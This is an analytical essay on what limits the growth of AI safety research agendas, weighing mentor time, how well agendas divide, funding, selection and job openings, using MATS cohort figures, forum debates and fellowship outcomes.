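How far a written guide can lower *s* depends on how much of the senior's judgment is tacit. If Connectors can't fully develop their skills by reading and experimenting alone, as people told yams and colleagues in 2024, no guide will reduce *s* to zero. Writing a guide too early is also risky. If Soares is right that fields often form around slightly wrong concepts, a clear guide to those concepts would lower *s* as much as a guide to the right ones. The agenda would then grow, but many juniors would be working quickly and independently on questions that didn't matter.

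The guide also has to be written by someone who understands the whole agenda. An agenda may therefore look indivisible because its only senior mentor has never had ten free weeks to write one. In that case, the structure could change, but the mentor's lack of time prevents it.

### What a new mentor adds to an agenda that divides badly

If the structure of the problem limits growth, an agenda whose steps all require understanding the whole agenda should hardly grow when it gains a mentor. This prediction doesn't follow from the supervision formula alone, because in the formula a second mentor doubles the number of juniors whether the first could supervise 4 or 16. We also have to assume that the new mentor lacks the founder's understanding of the agenda and must ask the founder about some of the juniors' questions.

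Suppose the founder can carry four juniors, as before. A new mentor with the same 8 hours a week takes on four more, but has to refer a share *r* of their questions to the founder. These take up 8*r* of the founder's hours, which leaves the founder time for 4 − 4*r* juniors. The agenda then has

8 − 4*r*

juniors in total. A new mentor who can answer everything brings the total to eight. One who has to refer half the questions brings it to six. If the new mentor has to refer all of them, the agenda still has four juniors, and the new mentor spends a day a week relaying questions.

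The agenda can also stall for a reason unrelated to the founder's hours. If the steps have to come in a fixed order, as in Soares's 25-year pieces, new juniors may find supervision and keep busy without bringing the answer any closer. A test of the prediction should therefore measure progress on the central question as well as the number of juniors.

A fair test also has to estimate, before the mentor arrives, how well an agenda divides. Otherwise, supporters of the structural view could explain every disappointing result by saying that the agenda must have been indivisible. Researchers could list the questions that juniors bring to the founder over a month and count how many someone else could have answered. They could also check whether juniors keep producing results that other researchers trust while the founder is on leave. If they do, *s* is probably low.

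A new mentor who trained under the founder has probably learned much of how the agenda fits together, and will need to refer fewer questions to the founder than an equally experienced outsider. If the structural view is right, mentors trained by the founder should therefore let an agenda add more juniors than outsiders do, and the difference should be largest in the agendas that are hardest to divide.

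## The case that money, selection and employers decide

On a third view, plenty of people could mentor and many agendas could use them, but funders, programme staff and employers decide who gets the chance. Foundations choose which programmes to fund, programme staff choose the mentors, mentors choose juniors, and employers choose which of those juniors can stay in the field. An agenda can stop growing at any of these steps, even if willing mentors have room for more juniors and the work is easy to divide.

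The earlier formula, in which the smallest of *M*, *F* and *A* sets the number of juniors placed, hides some of this, because *M* counts only the juniors that accepted mentors say they can take. Suppose 100 people each offer to mentor two juniors and a programme accepts 27 of them, so *M* is 54. If there is money for 80 juniors and there are plenty of good applicants, mentors seem to be the limit. But the programme could have raised *M* to 80 by accepting 13 more of the offers. Whether it should have depends on how well those 13 people would have mentored, and much of the argument over this view is about the quality of mentors like them.

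### A winter when mentors had room

In MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors wanted more juniors than the budget covered. This is the clearest case of money running out before mentors' capacity. Rocket and colleagues add that the applicants who just missed a place were generally quite talented, so a shortage of good applicants didn't limit the cohort either.

Rocket and colleagues also call mentor time a bottleneck, but they do so to explain why MATS makes its application process so difficult. Money determined how many juniors MATS could admit that winter. Mentors' time affected which juniors were worth admitting, since a weak one would use up hours the mentor could have spent on research.

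Money can also save mentors some time. MATS hired a company to test applicants' programming, but could afford tests for only 20 to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application to choose who took one. For the next cohort, MATS bought enough tests to screen everyone who applied to a mentor who needed engineers. If surveyed, the first cohort's mentors might have said they were short of time, even though part of the cause was a small budget for tests.

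Mentors also affect the budget. According to Rocket and colleagues, MATS's funding depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about a cohort's mentors. A mentor whom funders admire may therefore bring both supervision and money for juniors, while an equally good mentor with an unfashionable agenda brings only supervision. If the first mentor's agenda then grows, a shortage of mentors will seem to have been the limit, even though the second mentor still has unfilled places.

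Juniors needed money again when the main programme ended. Forty-two asked the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects, to pay for an extension, and 30 succeeded. Funding was one of the few career obstacles that more juniors named at the end of the programme than at the start. Rocket and colleagues suggest that the increase may be because fewer mentors hired their juniors straight away than after the previous cohort.

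One winter's shortage doesn't tell us much about other years. MATS was no longer short of money for its summer 2024 plans.

### Does a low acceptance rate mean wasted mentors?

MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Ryan Kidd gave these figures in November 2025 in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, and said mentor applications were growing by half each year. On the third view, the field is turning away most offers to mentor.

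MATS's acceptance rate alone doesn't support either view, because many of the rejected applicants might mentor badly. Suppose 100 people apply and MATS accepts 27. If only 27 of the applicants would be good mentors, MATS could have accepted all of them, and good mentors are scarce, as the first view claims. If 60 would be good, the limit is MATS's budget or preferences.

MATS's criteria imply that it turns down some people who could mentor well, such as excellent supervisors who already have plenty of PhD students or whose kind of research is already well represented. Turning down those with plenty of students may be a small loss, since they are already mentoring.

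People tend to interpret a low acceptance rate for juniors differently from a low rate for mentors. The rate for juniors fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* treats such low rates as a real risk of losing promising people. A low rate for mentors could equally mean that the field is losing promising mentors. MATS could check this by following the mentors it rejects. Some of them probably supervise for other programmes, and if their juniors do about as well as those of accepted mentors, good mentors were available. A cleaner test would be to accept a few borderline mentors by lottery and compare their juniors' work with that of the other mentors' juniors.

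The number of juniors per mentor has also fallen. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an analysis of MATS's selection, puts a cohort at about 120 juniors and 100 mentors, or 1.2 juniors per mentor. The winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 juniors and 23 mentors, or 2.7 per mentor. If mentors can still take as many juniors as they could then, the current 100 could take another 150 or so. This estimate is probably too high, since many mentors now share a stream and may advise the same junior together, but they could probably still supervise more than 120 people.

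### Empty places beside long queues

Weronika Zurek's review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many technical fellowships tend to accept fewer people than they have capacity for, even though many also accept under 3% of applicants. Zurek also identified 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships and says that at least a few of them did the same. Both findings come from Zurek's own research, which was unpublished when the review appeared in spring 2026. The review doesn't name the fellowships or count the unfilled places, so it is hard to know how much weight to give these claims.

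The claim is compatible with *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 forum post that starts from the observation that far more people apply than organisations have capacity to accept. A fellowship with 40 places and 2,000 applicants has to reject nearly everyone who applies, but it may still fill only 35 places if its staff think only 35 applicants are good enough.

If mentors and money are available for all 40 places, *A* is the limit, and the people who set the standard decide what *A* is. They may have set the standard well. Zurek thinks the empty governance places might show how hard it is to find people who meet the basic requirements. But staff who receive thousands of applications can't spend long on each, and even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well. One of Zurek's suggestions is that programmes let applicants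 whom other programmes narrowly rejected go straight to an interview. If many of these applicants turned out to be good, that would show that hurried selection had left some places empty.

Those who think mentors' time limits growth can reasonably reply that mentors may prefer an empty place to a junior who needs a lot of help. In that case, the high standard protects mentors' time. Asking mentors why each place stayed empty would test this. The view gains support if mentors say they couldn't have spared the hours to teach the applicants, but not if they say nobody could do the work.

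Large employers are a clearer case of rules limiting growth. MATS found that headcount limits were holding some of them back in late 2025, and a new mentor would not have helped these organisations. But MATS presents them as exceptions to the more common shortage of supervisors, and doesn't say how many there were.

### A few dozen people give out the money

An agenda can lack funding even when donors have plenty of money, because few people decide where it goes. Zurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. Together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total were $300 million, each would have to find good uses for an average of $5 to $10 million. Hazell says the teams are so stretched that they often leave promising opportunities unfunded.

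Zurek thinks that well over half of the philanthropic money probably comes from Coefficient Giving, which doesn't fund some whole groups of projects. An agenda in one of those groups may have no other funder, however many mentors it has. Kidd complains that grantmakers have slowed the growth of young organisations, sometimes on purpose. He mentions an influential 2022 memo arguing that building a mass movement would dilute the field's quality. He accepts, though, that slowing an organisation down is sometimes right.

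The shortage of grantmakers looks a lot like the shortage of mentors. Grantmakers also have to judge which research is promising, and one who works on AI governance told Zurek that moving a senior person into grantmaking usually means giving up a huge amount of other valuable work. So when money seems to be the limit, the cause may be that foundations, too, lack people with experienced judgment. But Hazell took his job at Coefficient Giving soon after graduate school, and a colleague there writes that even junior grantmakers can help. If that's right, foundations could relieve their shortage faster than a new leader can be trained for an agenda.

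### Who chose the mix of agendas?

Programmes also influence which agendas grow. At MATS's closing symposium in winter 2023–24, 52% of the talks were on interpretability, and 37% were on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a network from its components. MATS decided that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and planned to reduce its share of the next cohort, giving more places to evaluations (tests of what models can and will do), scalable oversight and control.

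MATS made this decision even though, as Rocket and colleagues note, mechanistic interpretability remained a strong interest among prospective juniors and mentors. Nobody had found that the work was hard to divide or that its mentors had no room for more juniors. The organisers wanted a different mix of research, and MATS was large enough for their choice to affect the whole field. This is good evidence that selection decides where juniors go within a programme, but weaker evidence about the agenda as a whole, since rejected applicants could still learn interpretability elsewhere.

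Individual mentors also influenced the earlier mix of agendas. Neel Nanda alone supervised 10 of that winter's 63 juniors, and an agenda with a mentor willing to take ten people tends to account for many of the projects at a symposium.

The dispute is fiercer over theoretical work. In the November 2025 comments, Kidd described an increasing shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and agendas, which he thought explained one critic's impression that participants had got worse. Another commenter accused MATS of having "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in technical alignment and replacing them with mentors who worked on easy but useless ones. The commenter thought anyone who tries to multiply their effect through other people faces this risk, because those people tend to switch to an easier problem.

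The commenter named no mentors, and MATS's stated reasons for its choices don't fit the charge well. MATS says it wants a "diverse portfolio of research bets" so that the field isn't lost if some agendas fail. Its executives consider whether an unusual agenda could lead to a paradigm shift if one is needed, and it planned an advisory board of senior figures to help choose mentors. According to Kidd, MATS also uses a measure of research diversity when it selects mentors, and as a result the number of strong Connectors among juniors has generally risen, even though their share of the cohort seems to have fallen. MATS's *Stream overview* still includes theory streams.

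The theorists' share of mentors can fall without anyone being dropped. If a programme has 5 theorists among 20 mentors and grows to 100 mentors by adding 80 empirical ones, the theorists' share falls from 25% to 5% while all five stay. Theorists may also have stopped applying, or funders may have preferred empirical work. A list of who applied to each cohort and whom MATS accepted would settle most of this. It would not settle which problems are the real ones, which is much of what the commenter and MATS disagree about.

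Another critic in the same discussion objected that almost nobody on MATS's staff is a great researcher, which makes it harder for them to steer the programme. This is open to doubt, but it would matter if true. If selectors can't judge an agenda directly, they have to rely on its reputation and on results that outsiders can recognise, and both favour agendas that already produce papers quickly. The structure of a problem would then affect how fast its agenda grows by influencing which mentors are chosen, even if a mentor could supervise many juniors on it.

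### The jobs at the end

A fellowship lasts only a few months, so an agenda keeps growing only if someone then employs the people it trained. When tilmanr proposed new kinds of training programme in a forum post, a commenter replied that the bottleneck was a lack of paid positions, because the field was short of funds. Without jobs, most trainees would lose their new skills or leave. If programmes train 100 juniors for an agenda each year and employers have posts for 40, doubling the number of mentors would not make the agenda grow faster in the long run.

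Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs a five-month fellowship called Astra. *Astra Fellowship* (bruce, 2026) reports that 80% of the first cohort went on to full-time jobs in AI safety. That makes a general shortage of posts less likely, although Astra is selective and presents itself as a route to employment. Particular agendas could still be short of posts.

AI companies now run their own fellowships. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on empirical projects that Anthropic's mentors pitch and that fit the company's research priorities. Almeida (2026) reports that more than 40% of the first cohort later joined the company. Anthropic now reports over 35% for all past cohorts, so the rate has probably dropped a little as the programme has grown. OpenAI began a pilot fellowship in September 2026. It also publishes a list of priority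 areas and is especially interested in work that is "empirically grounded".

These programmes may be the best evidence that willing mentors exist. Some of Anthropic's researchers had mentored for MATS for years before early 2025, and others presumably could have. Once Anthropic paid for fellows and wanted its staff to mentor them, more than 200 people got supervision. We don't know how much of their own research the mentors gave up, or how many of the fellows would otherwise have had a mentor elsewhere.

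The prospect of a job probably also affects what juniors choose to study. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 juniors which organisations interested them for their careers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the most popular. MATS explained that most of the juniors were working on agendas whose leading teams were at such companies. Interpretability accounted for 44% of them and oversight or control for 17%, compared with 8% for agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. A reader replied that people probably also chose those agendas because they wanted to work at the companies. The reader also pointed out that the cohort's interests resulted from how MATS selected its mentors and juniors, and that a fellowship called ERA had given two-thirds of its places to governance.

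Employers still mostly want Iterators, but MATS's report on its 2025 interviews suggests that training people who can set new agendas may be worth more to the field. Organisations hire for the agendas they already have, so a programme that judges itself by how many of its juniors find jobs will tend to enlarge those agendas.

Some work grows with little help from fellowships. According to the same interviews, AI companies mostly use their own engineers, who already know the systems, to staff the teams that build safety measures into their products. The work requires years of industry experience, and nobody can study it properly from outside. Such a team could double in a year if its company moved engineers onto it, and another hundred fellowship mentors would make little difference.

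### Money first, mentors later

If this view is right, an agenda should start to grow after funders or employers commit to it, and its mentors should appear afterwards. Researchers who had lacked funded places for juniors could take some on, people in industry could move across for a secure job, and some juniors could start supervising sooner. If senior mentors are the limit instead, money should go unused until an agenda finds them.

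MATS's attempt to add governance mentors fits the first view better, since MATS had money by 2024 and still found few of them. Defenders of the third view could reply that MATS offered little commitment because its future in governance was uncertain, and that four mentors after two years with few was a start. That reply is fair, but if the third view allows a delay of any length, it can explain any outcome. Its defenders should set a limit on the delay in advance, perhaps two years.

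MATS's expansion is a better test of whether mentors are scarce. With its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS moved to three fellowships a year and opened new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations. If would-be mentors are waiting for places, the extra cohort should bring in people who weren't supervising anyone before. If mentors are scarce, MATS will probably have to use the same ones more often, lower its standard for accepting them, or take them from other programmes.

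An Anthropic share sale may provide a much larger test. Zurek cites a prediction market that in spring 2026 gave an 84% chance of Anthropic going public by the end of March 2027, and expects a sale to bring in more money than the field's grantmakers are ready to manage. The timing of a sale has little to do with how many mentors any agenda has, so it would be more informative than an ordinary grant. The new donors might favour agendas that resemble Anthropic's, so researchers would need to compare agendas by how much money each received. On the third view, those that received the most should have noticeably more mentors within about two years. If they still have the same few mentors despite the money, the first view will look much stronger.

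## How many juniors one senior can supervise

A new mentor helps an agenda more if each mentor can supervise many juniors. MATS has published figures for most of its cohorts since 2022, which show how many juniors its mentors have taken in practice. MATS's *Summer 2022* covers the first full-scale cohort, *Winter 2023* the next, and *Summer 2026* the most recent in the table.

| Cohort | Juniors | Mentors | Juniors per mentor |
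|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 3.2 or 2.7 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 | about 100 | 1.2 |

For winter 2023–24, Rocket and colleagues write that 20 mentors supervised the juniors, but later name 23. The summer 2026 figures are round numbers that MATS announced in advance. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* counts 108 people who accepted an offer for summer 2026, and MATS (2026) reports that three streams dropped out before or during the cohort.

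Between 2022 and 2026, the number of juniors at MATS roughly quadrupled while the number of mentors rose fourteenfold. MATS therefore grew by adding mentors, and the average mentor now has far fewer juniors. At the 2022 ratio of juniors to mentors, about 27 mentors would have been enough for the summer of 2026.

Mentors may be able to supervise more juniors than MATS assigns them. MATS decides how to distribute its places, and may value a new mentor's first junior above an experienced mentor's eighth. If MATS had 100 acceptable mentors and money for 120 juniors, it would then assign about one junior to each mentor, even if most could take three.

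Some mentors take far more juniors than others. Neel Nanda took ten in winter 2023–24, while the other mentors averaged 2.4 to 2.8. He planned to take about eight for summer 2026, according to MATS (2025), and has worked with about 60 in all. Few people have had that much practice, so eight to ten is probably close to the most a mentor can supervise in one cohort.

An average also counts all mentors equally, though applicants clearly prefer some to others. In winter 2023–24, some mentors accepted a third of their applicants and others only 2.6%. Adding a mentor few people want to work with lowers the ratio as much as adding a popular one.

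### Shared juniors and part-time mentors

Dividing juniors by mentors tells us how many people each mentor supervises only if every junior has exactly one mentor. If a cohort has *J* juniors and *M* mentors, and each junior has *k* mentors on average, then the average mentor advises

*J* × *k* / *M*

juniors. For 120 juniors and 100 mentors, this is 1.2 if each junior has one mentor and 2.4 if each has two. Much of the fall in the table could therefore come from mentors sharing juniors.

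Mentors share juniors in at least one MATS stream, the "megastream", where researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere pitch projects. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and makes the main decisions. Other researchers can join as co-mentors, and some get as involved as the primary mentor. A researcher whose project nobody picks might count as a mentor without supervising anyone. At ARC, some juniors work with several mentors, and a typical junior spends about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work.

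The table also leaves out juniors from earlier cohorts. In winter 2023–24, 50 of the 63 juniors applied for an extension. If the same share of a 120-person cohort applies and MATS accepts 80% of the applicants, about 76 people will stay on. With three cohorts a year and six-month extensions, MATS would have roughly 115 juniors in extensions at any time, nearly as many as in the main programme. Juniors in extensions need less of their mentors' time, but a mentor with one junior in the current cohort may well be advising another from the previous one.

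The ratio also doesn't count the people a mentor supervises elsewhere, such as a professor's PhD students or a company team lead's staff. Some of the winter 2023–24 mentors said that without MATS they would have mentored for another programme, so some of the time they gave MATS would otherwise have gone to other juniors.

### Two hours a week

Hours are a better measure of a mentor's load than headcount. In winter 2023–24, the median junior reported that their mentor spent 2.0 hours a week communicating with them. The mean was 3.0 hours, so a minority must have received much more.

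Multiplying the mean by 63 juniors gives 189 hours a week, or 8 to 9.5 hours for each mentor, which is about one working day. This estimate could be too high, because three juniors in the same one-hour meeting would each report an hour. It could also be too low, because juniors reported communication and wouldn't see all the time a mentor spent reading drafts or thinking about their projects.

If juniors in summer 2026 also got three hours each, the average mentor would have given only 3.6 hours a week. Either mentors now give MATS much less time than they did in 2024, or juniors now get more attention. MATS could find out which by asking the same question again.

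How much time an extra junior takes depends a lot on how the mentor arranges meetings. In one of MATS's agent foundations streams, the mentor by default meets each junior for an hour a week and the whole group for two hours. Four juniors therefore take six hours a week, and a fifth would add another hour. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability, instead schedules one hour a week for his whole group and often adds meetings when someone is stuck. Another junior wouldn't add to his scheduled hours but would probably mean more of these extra meetings.

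Mentors also save time by putting several juniors on one project. At New York University's Alignment Research Group, mentors offered each small project team an hour a week. Nanda's juniors in the same cohort had joined in pairs and continued the projects they had started together, so ten juniors may have had only five projects between them. At two hours a week per project, supervising them would take ten hours a week instead of twenty.

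The number of projects may therefore limit a mentor more than the number of people. This favours agendas whose projects can use a team. For example, three people can build a set of tests for deceptive behaviour together, but if they were trying to settle a definition, each might need to talk to the mentor separately.

### How little supervision is enough?

If juniors needed only half an hour a week with a mentor, each mentor could take several times as many. In one online discussion of how to learn research, the original poster thought that most people need at least an hour every other week, and that few researchers have both the skill and the time to teach research taste. A commenter disagreed that mentors are scarce, arguing that programmes such as MATS keep finding good new ones and that very many people would gladly give 30 minutes a week to train future researchers.

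An hour every other week averages 30 minutes a week, so the two of them roughly agree on how much time a junior needs. They disagree about how many people will give that time.

Another reply in that discussion made the better objection that fellowships last a few months while PhD supervision lasts years. A junior who gets two hours a week for ten weeks has 20 hours with a mentor. A PhD student with half an hour a week gets about 100 hours over four years. If taste comes from seeing which choices work out, the student also benefits from being there when the results arrive. The commenter who doubted the shortage guessed that many MATS mentors would happily continue after the programme, but had no figures.

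Among MATS alumni from winter 2023–24, 54% of those who left after the main programme had published at least one paper by May 2026, compared with 76% of those who stayed for the extension. For the summer 2024 cohort, the figures were 62% and 94%. More time probably helps people finish papers, but MATS also picks the most promising juniors for extensions, so the gap is an upper estimate of the effect of the extra months. The estimate is also rough because each group has only 25 to 42 people.

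SPAR accepted about 300 people in a single round in 2025, three times as many as MATS. Kidd thinks it can take more people because it is remote and part-time and pays no stipends. He would bet that the average SPAR participant's research has much less impact than the average MATS junior's, but he admits that other differences between the programmes could explain this, and he suggests following the participants of several programmes over time. Funders could use such a study to decide whether to pay for many lightly supervised juniors or a few closely supervised ones, provided it also recorded how strong each junior was at the start.

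Juniors' comments to Rocket and colleagues suggest that mentorship helps less when supervision is thin. One, who called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS, had a mentor who read updates daily and sent ideas several times a week. Another had a remote mentor and, near the end, only one meeting of 20 to 30 minutes a week. That junior did the project mostly alone or with others' help, and rated mentorship a small part of the programme's value. A third wished the mentor had had more time but called the time she did give extremely valuable, so even a little time with a good mentor may be very useful.

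Mentors who spend little time with people also learn little about them. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* recalled helping the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The participant whose plans changed most obviously after their conversations quit a job in another field a few months later and went to OpenAI to make AI more capable. The commenter thought the workshops were probably good overall. But someone who changes people's careers in a few conversations can't foresee much of what they will do next, and the same is partly true of a mentor who meets a junior for half an hour a week.

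### Did larger cohorts get worse?

If MATS had stretched its mentors too thin as it grew, we might expect its juniors to do worse. People who know the programme well disagree about whether they have. In November 2025, Kidd said that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which shared a campus with MATS in winter 2023–24, replied that it was "very very obvious" that the median participant had got worse over the last few cohorts. He said that by the end of a programme, half the juniors couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. He allowed that they might be better at machine learning.

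Kidd rejected the claim about half the juniors. He agreed that they now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than they did three years earlier, but he thought this was good. His evidence of rising quality was acceptance rates, mentor ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, the programming test that MATS buys.

The acceptance rate didn't persuade Habryka. He worried that MATS increasingly attracts people who want a prestigious, well-paid job in machine learning, and many such applicants would also lower the rate. He also guessed that mentors' ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted little besides machine-learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct and called it "a feature, not a bug". So they agree on much of what happened and disagree mainly about what makes a good alignment researcher.

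Others offered explanations unrelated to supervision. One commenter suggested that the first cohorts drew people who had cared about AI safety for years, and that most of those people have now been through the programme. Someone who took part in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 thought that quality had gone down slightly, but that the 2023 cohort had more very incompetent people as well as more very impressive ones. Another commenter suggested that a few exceptional people do most of the good. If so, a cohort with a lower average and a wider spread could still have been worth more.

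The cohorts that Habryka prefers had the most juniors per mentor. If he is right, those cohorts were better even with three or four juniors per mentor, though people who had thought about alignment for years may have needed less help. If Kidd is right, later juniors were better, and each mentor had fewer of them. Closer supervision could have caused that improvement, but so could stricter selection. We can't learn much from either view about how many juniors a mentor can supervise.

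MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* has the best available numbers. It is part of an unsigned analysis that MATS produced in May 2026 to help design later selection rounds. Mentors rated each junior on skill in the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, and the analysis averages the four scores.

| Cohort | Juniors rated | Mean rating out of 10 | Share rated 8 or higher |
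|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

MATS concludes that the ratings were remarkably stable. Kidd said they had consistently increased, but at the time, ratings from the last three cohorts had risen slightly and then fallen to just below where they started. He may have been thinking of earlier cohorts, which the analysis leaves out. Judging by the spread of the scores, the later rise to 7.52 is larger than chance would usually produce, but the mentors also changed between cohorts, and a few generous ones could account for some of the increase.

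The ratings don't support Habryka's claim of a continuous decline either. They include knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, which are close to what he thinks has been lost. However, MATS (2026) finds that the four scores mostly rise and fall together, and suggests that a mentor who likes a junior's work rates everything about them highly. Better engineering could therefore hide a real fall in understanding. Habryka asked for ratings broken down by individual mentor, which would at least remove the effect of changing mentors. Giving every cohort a short written test on the main arguments about AI risk would address his complaint more directly.

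The number of juniors per mentor fell from about 3 just before these four cohorts to 1.2 just after them. If having one or two extra juniors had seriously harmed the others, ratings should have improved as the number fell, but they improved only a little, if at all. This is weak evidence, since mentors may rate juniors against what they have come to expect. But it suggests that MATS could assign more juniors to each mentor without much loss of quality, if the mentors had time.

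### What research managers save

Programmes can also try to reduce how much of a mentor's time each junior needs. MATS's main attempt is research management, which grew out of a service for juniors called Scholar Support. Juniors could book Scholar Support sessions about planning, productivity or their careers. But the staff rarely met the mentors, and two juniors with the same mentor might see different staff members. After the trial with Ethan Perez, MATS gave most of the next cohort a research manager who followed all of one mentor's juniors and reported to the mentor.

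The median mentor in winter 2023–24 estimated a gain of 4 productive hours over the ten weeks, or 24 minutes a week, much less than Perez's enthusiasm might suggest. The median junior took two hours of a mentor's time a week, so this gain would cover about a fifth of a junior. The mean gain was 8.9 hours, enough for almost half of one. The mentors who answered gained about 130 hours in total, which would cover six or seven juniors at two hours a week, or growth of about 10% in a cohort of 63.

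Juniors gained far more, about 1,200 hours in total. One reason is that research managers often gave help nobody else would have given. When MATS asked mentors whether they would have spent the extra time themselves, 57% said probably not. For these mentors, a research manager gives juniors more help but doesn't free many hours for supervising others. The other 43% said they probably or almost certainly would have spent the time, so a manager could let them supervise more juniors.

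The hours saved may also understate the value to mentors. One mentor said the research manager helped a junior write reports in the expected form, so the mentor could concentrate on the content. The manager also passed on small doubts and dissatisfactions that the mentor would have caught much later or not at all. The median mentor valued the service at $3,000, which is a lot for four hours. Perhaps mentors valued better-run projects more than the time saved.

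Research managers can take over more of a mentor's work if they understand the research, and 40% of the mentors who had a research manager suggested that the manager could use more research experience. But someone with enough experience to judge whether a result is interesting is close to being a mentor, and the field is short of such people. A programme can more easily hire someone to notice that a junior has been stuck for a week than someone who knows what the junior should try next.

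*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that juniors found research management more helpful in the extension than in the main programme, largely because their mentors were less engaged and expected more independence. The best use of research managers may therefore be to support juniors who already know what they are doing, so that mentors can spend their time on those who don't.

### Training thirty people and keeping ten

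Mentors can also teach many people at once and give individual attention only to the best. Nanda's training phase is the clearest example. In winter 2023–24, his 30 candidates spent three weeks watching him do research live, attending his lectures on interpretability, reading papers in groups and programming in pairs. He then chose ten to keep based on a two-week sprint. For summer 2026, he planned to take about 32 people into five weeks of online exploration and keep about eight.

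A lecture takes Nanda the same time for 30 people as for 10. If he spent 40 hours on the whole phase (a guess), that would be an hour and twenty minutes per candidate, less than the median junior gets from a mentor in a week. Live research sessions may pass on some tacit judgment, since people can see him abandon an idea and hear why. But in a lecture he can't tell each junior when their own idea is bad.

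The training phase also gives Nanda much better information about juniors than their applications do. MATS (2026) tried to predict mentors' ratings from juniors' applications, and could explain only 8% to 34% of the variation, depending on the cohort. Nanda should learn more from seeing juniors spend two weeks researching a problem in his own area, including how much help each one needs. By the earlier formula for supervision, the number of juniors he can supervise depends on how often each one needs him.

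The burden falls mainly on the people he turns down. With 30 candidates and ten places, 20 people spend a month or more on training without getting a fellowship. Rocket and colleagues think the training was probably worthwhile for them anyway, and point out that many others chose to follow it with no chance of a place. MATS could pay stipends to only 24 of the trainees, and 15 others took part unpaid. People in an earlier round also complained that candidates might not learn until near the end that they had no place, after turning down other summer plans. The 2026 schedule deals with this, since candidates heard in mid-March whether they had a place in a programme that started in June.

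Other mentors can also recruit from one mentor's training phase. Conmy planned to interview people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda couldn't take. If several mentors in one agenda shared a training phase, each would spend less time on selection, and fewer trained people would be left without a mentor. This should work best where many mentors want similar skills, as in interpretability. A theorist who wants one unusual person might not gain much.

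### Letting software read the applications

Choosing juniors takes mentors' time before any supervision starts. Until 2025, each MATS stream read its own applications. MATS centralised part of the review for winter 2026 and all of the early stages for summer 2026, with language models doing much of the reading.

A model first rejected applicants who clearly fell below the minimum. Models then graded the rest against written criteria. For the empirical track, MATS combined the grades into one score:

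score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS reduced an applicant's research-skills grade if their experience was far from the streams they wanted. Half of the technical grade came from machine-learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics. Mentors saw only the applicants who passed this stage, then ranked the ones they wanted.

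*How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 1,991 of 2,203 applicants passed the first screen and that the scores cut these to 804, though another part of the same analysis puts the second number at 1,059. If each of the 1,187 people removed by the scores would have applied to three streams, and a mentor would have spent ten minutes on each application, central review saved about 600 hours, or six for each of the 100 mentors. Supervising a junior for two hours a week takes 24 hours over a twelve-week programme, so each mentor saved about a quarter of the time needed for one junior. A research manager saves the median mentor a similar amount. A popular mentor with hundreds of applicants would save much more from central review.

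It is harder to tell whether the scores removed the right people. When an applicant whom a stream ranked was compared with one whom no stream ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time. This is partly a result of the design, because mentors couldn't rank anyone the scores had already removed. Among applicants who reached the mentors, the figure was 68%, while chance would give 50%. Both figures measure only how often the scores agree with mentors' choices. MATS did not yet have ratings of how the chosen juniors performed.

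Across three cohorts, applicants with high scores on CodeSignal, a programming test, were much more likely to get into MATS, but among those admitted, the scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. Nobody rated the applicants MATS rejected, so the test may still have kept out people who couldn't program. But above some minimum score, mentors seem to have chosen juniors partly on a result that was little help in predicting how they would do. MATS (2026) recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

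### AI agents as juniors or as mentors

If AI systems can grade applications, they might also do some of the work that juniors do or answer some of the questions that mentors do. Kidd, like most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed in late 2025, expected AI to take over more of the Iterators' work. He thought the field might see a surge in Connectors once agents could test their theoretical ideas. (An agent here is an AI system that carries out a long task, such as running an experiment, with little human help.)

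Some seniors may want a junior mainly for this kind of work. In the same discussion, Kidd responded to the accusation that MATS had "kicked out" mentors who worked on the real problems. The critic had two people in mind, and Kidd said one of them seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. He called their research important and the decision tough, and had offered both help with hiring. A senior like that could perhaps use an agent instead, and the agenda could then progress without another junior.

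How much AI agents would help depends on whether seniors are short of good ideas or of help carrying them out. In a related discussion, one commenter argued that most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, so execution is the bottleneck. Another replied that this has been true for years and that the field still lacks ideas likely to solve alignment. Agents could quickly relieve the shortage of juniors if execution is the bottleneck, but if the field lacks such ideas, they will mostly produce more results on questions that weren't very important.

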